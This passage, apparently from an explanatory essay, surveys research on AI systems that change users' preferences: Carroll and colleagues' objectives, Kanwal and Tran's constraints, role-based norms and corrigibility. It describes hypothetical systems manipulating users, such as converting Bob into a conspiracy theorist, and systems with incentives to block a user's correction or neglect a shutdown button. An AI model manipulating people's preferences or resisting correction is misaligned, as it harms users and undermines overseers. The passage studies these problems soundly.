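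Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same scores as the first. Diana is on the sofa scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudges, and energised Diana wants them. Many people who would side with natural Bob would also side with energised Diana, but no formula based only on the scores can favour both. Carroll and colleagues accept that this result depends partly on the model omitting whatever distinguishes the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could list every such detail in practice.

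The result under real-time reward also depends on the size of the scores. A defender of real-time reward might think that −100 is too mild for natural Bob, given what will happen to him. If he scored the first step at −1,000, ten steps of influence would total −100 and the system would not influence him. But influenced Bob could then double his own scores to 200, which would bring the total back to 800, and the two could keep raising the size of their scores forever. Pettigrew's weighted average, which is not among the eight, has a related weakness. Unless natural Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight, the average favours converting him, because influenced Bob uses bigger numbers.

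The failure of these eight objectives does not prove that every objective fails, and the examples are tiny, with scores chosen to illustrate a point. Still, the model assumes that the system knows every reward function Bob could have and exactly how its actions would change them. If choosing an objective is hard under those conditions, better data about people will not make it easy. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

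### Why doing nothing always passes

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Its name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", which is a test that a policy $\pi$ passes if every set of preferences the person could reach scores it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $\theta$'s reward function. Inaction always passes, even when one of the selves hates it, because the test compares it with itself and only requires it to score at least as high. Influenced Bob scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but natural Bob vetoes the alternatives because he loses 110 points for each step of conspiracy theories.

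From the policies that pass, ParetoUD then selects one that no other passing policy beats by some set of preferences while being at least as good by all the rest. Inaction can fail this test, which Kanwal and Tran overlook when they object that inaction always satisfies the whole criterion. They are probably right that inaction would often be selected in practice, because the more ways a person could change, the more possible selves can veto a policy.

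The example in which ParetoUD recommends a policy over inaction is more worrying than reassuring. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the recommended policy is to frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. By his original preferences, the result scores 0 because he drinks as much as he wanted. By his new preferences, it scores −5, mostly because he is now anxious, but drinking one unit would score even lower. The policy therefore beats inaction by both sets of preferences.

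The anxiety does not affect the comparison because it lowers all of anxious Charlie's scores equally. The test ranks outcomes by the preferences of each possible self, but it does not measure whether becoming one self is worse than becoming another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express meta-preferences of this kind, and suggest that later versions should let reward functions score changes from one reward function to another.

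### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran want to govern influence on people's preferences, since they think it is impossible to avoid. Their model, Constructive Alignment, keeps track of five things at each time $t$. Suppose a cooking app is helping Hana plan her dinners. The world state $x_t$ includes what is in her fridge. Her preference state $\theta_t$ has several layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and her belief state $b_t$ includes what she thinks salt does to her heart. The action $a_t$ is the app's suggestion of soup. The interaction structure $m_t$ is the way the app presents it, for example by putting soup at the top of a list or by asking her an open question. All five affect what comes next:

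$$(x_{t+1},\, \theta_{t+1},\, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t,\, \theta_t,\, b_t,\, a_t,\, m_t)$$

Separating beliefs from preferences improves the model because it distinguishes an app that misinforms Hana about salt from one that changes what she enjoys. Separating the layout $m_t$ from the suggestion $a_t$ helps assign responsibility, since designers choose the layout and the trained system chooses the suggestion. The drawback is that the app cannot observe her preferences $\theta_t$ or beliefs $b_t$ and has to infer both from what she does and says.

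The system tries to increase its estimate of Hana's well-being over the whole history, subject to constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, although the designers impose them and she need not hold them.

The coherence constraint limits how much the layers of a person's preferences conflict over time. One measure Kanwal and Tran suggest counts the pairs of options that two layers rank differently. If Hana's wants put television above a walk and a walk above phoning her mother, and her values put them in the reverse order, the layers disagree about all three pairs. The app could bring the count to zero by helping her to enjoy the phone calls or by persuading her that family matters less than she thought. Kanwal and Tran's own example favours adjusting a person's practical goals to fit her deeper commitments, but the measures they propose are symmetrical, so either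 change would satisfy the constraint.

The endorsement constraint limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back at the end, at time $T$:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole history, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if the person would prefer some readily available revision of that history. This rules out pushing Derek into poetry and leaving him there, because he would end up wishing the system had not done it.

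The constraint does not protect Bob. After ten steps of conspiracy theories, he scores his history at 1,000 and would not revise any of it, so his dissatisfaction is zero. He is equally content at the end if the system leaves him alone. Like final reward, the constraint evaluates each history using the preferences that history produced, so it limits only the influence that people come to regret. It is somewhat safer than final reward because it limits regret and does not reward the system for additional approval, but it would not stop a system that had other reasons to convert Bob.

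The main answer to this is bounded influence, which limits the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and those under a baseline policy, both at any one time and added up over the whole period. If natural Bob is at 0, influenced Bob is at 1, and the limit at any one time is 0.5, the system exceeds the limit as soon as it converts him, however enthusiastic he later becomes.

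Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control the speed of change, but as they write it, it caps how far the person may be from the baseline. It would allow an overnight jump of 0.4 but not a gradual move of 0.6 over ten years. The formula also compares averages, so a system that tossed a coin to decide whether to push someone to the far left or the far right could leave the average unchanged and appear to have had no influence.

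Epistemic integrity would also protect Bob if the theories are false. It requires that the expected error in any belief that shapes his preferences does not grow. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the moon landings were staged, and the system raises this to 90 per cent. The squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.81, so the policy violates the constraint. But the constraint does not prevent influence that works without false beliefs, such as showing someone true crime clips until she prefers them.

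The last constraint, empowerment, is the vaguest. When the system is unsure what a person wants, or her preferences conflict, it should favour actions that keep her options open, including the option to change her mind. This would count against isolating Bob from friends who might argue with him. Kanwal and Tran do not give empowerment its own formula, though they mention existing measures of how strongly a person's actions affect what happens to her next.

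Together these constraints close much of the gap left by endorsement, but only after someone has chosen the baseline and the limits. If Kate is already addicted to a drug, and the baseline is what would happen without the system, then helping her to stop wanting it counts as influence and uses up the budget, whether or not she asked for the help. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for cases like addiction, and say that intervening may be necessary to preserve a person's agency. They present the constraints as one possible set and leave most of the numerical values unspecified. The paper contains no experiment, so it is unknown how well the constraints would work with real people.

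### Norms for a role

Another response is to stop using preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences represent human values poorly and that theories of rational choice do not determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning an AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. In their view, the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

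This helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their scores were identical. People hire a personal trainer to push them when they would rather stay on the sofa, so nudging Diana is part of the job, within limits. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is not part of a news service's job, because nobody uses one for that purpose. The system can use these roles to tell the cases apart without working out which version of Bob or Diana is the real one.

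A role can also stay the same while the wants of the person being served change. A good librarian may bring a reader books on gardening one year and on divorce the next, and her standards do not require her to predict or approve of the change. On this approach, the librarian errs when she breaks a standard, for example by hiding a book or lying about its contents. The reader's dissatisfaction is at most a sign that something may have gone wrong.

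The standards for librarians took generations to develop, though, and some AI systems have roles with no close precedent. An AI companion that talks to someone every night is partly a friend, partly a product and perhaps partly a therapist, and these have conflicting norms. A friend may tell you you're wrong about your brother, whereas a therapist would usually help you reach your own view. Companions can also influence which norms people agree on. If millions of people get used to companions that flatter them, they may come to regard flattery as part of the role, and people negotiating the norms later would then approve it.

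Role norms are still compatible with a fixed criterion in the broad sense. For example, a rule that subtracts one point for every lie stays the same whatever the listener wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base the rule on an agreement among the people affected instead of on one person's choices.

### Set points that people can change

When people's preferences change, they can reset a household thermostat by turning its dial. An AI system could likewise have a bounded target that people are free to reset. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts this kind of correction. Corrigibility is harder to build into a system that plans ahead than into a thermostat.

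Suppose a heating system scores highest when the room is at 20 °C and loses 1 point an hour for each degree of error. If the householder is about to turn the dial down to 18 °C, the system can predict that the room will be 2 degrees below its current target and that it will lose 2 points an hour, so it has an incentive to stop her. A bounded target does not remove this incentive, because the system loses points whenever the room moves away from 20 °C.

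The designers could make the score follow the dial instead. But if the system loses 2 more points an hour heating the room to 20 than to 18, it gains when she turns the dial down, and has a reason to talk her into it. The designers could cancel this gain by deducting 20 points whenever she turns the dial down at the start of a ten-hour evening, so that the system's total is the same whichever setting she chooses. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) examines this kind of compensation for a button that shuts a system down. One problem it identifies is that a system indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working.

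Indifference also removes only the incentive to influence people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues deliberately count side effects as influence, since a system can change what people want while pursuing an unrelated goal. Even with no incentive to persuade the householder, the heating system might accustom her to a cooler room by responding slowly to the dial.

Present-day chatbots have a set point that people can change, at least in principle. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training on human feedback as a control loop in which the language model is the system under control, the feedback is the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. Developers first train a reward model on people's judgements, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model acts as the set point,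 and developers can change it by retraining it on new judgements.

Carroll and colleagues warn that even regular retraining may not undo lock-in. Bob can still change the system's target, but if the system has already turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories when the developers next consult him.
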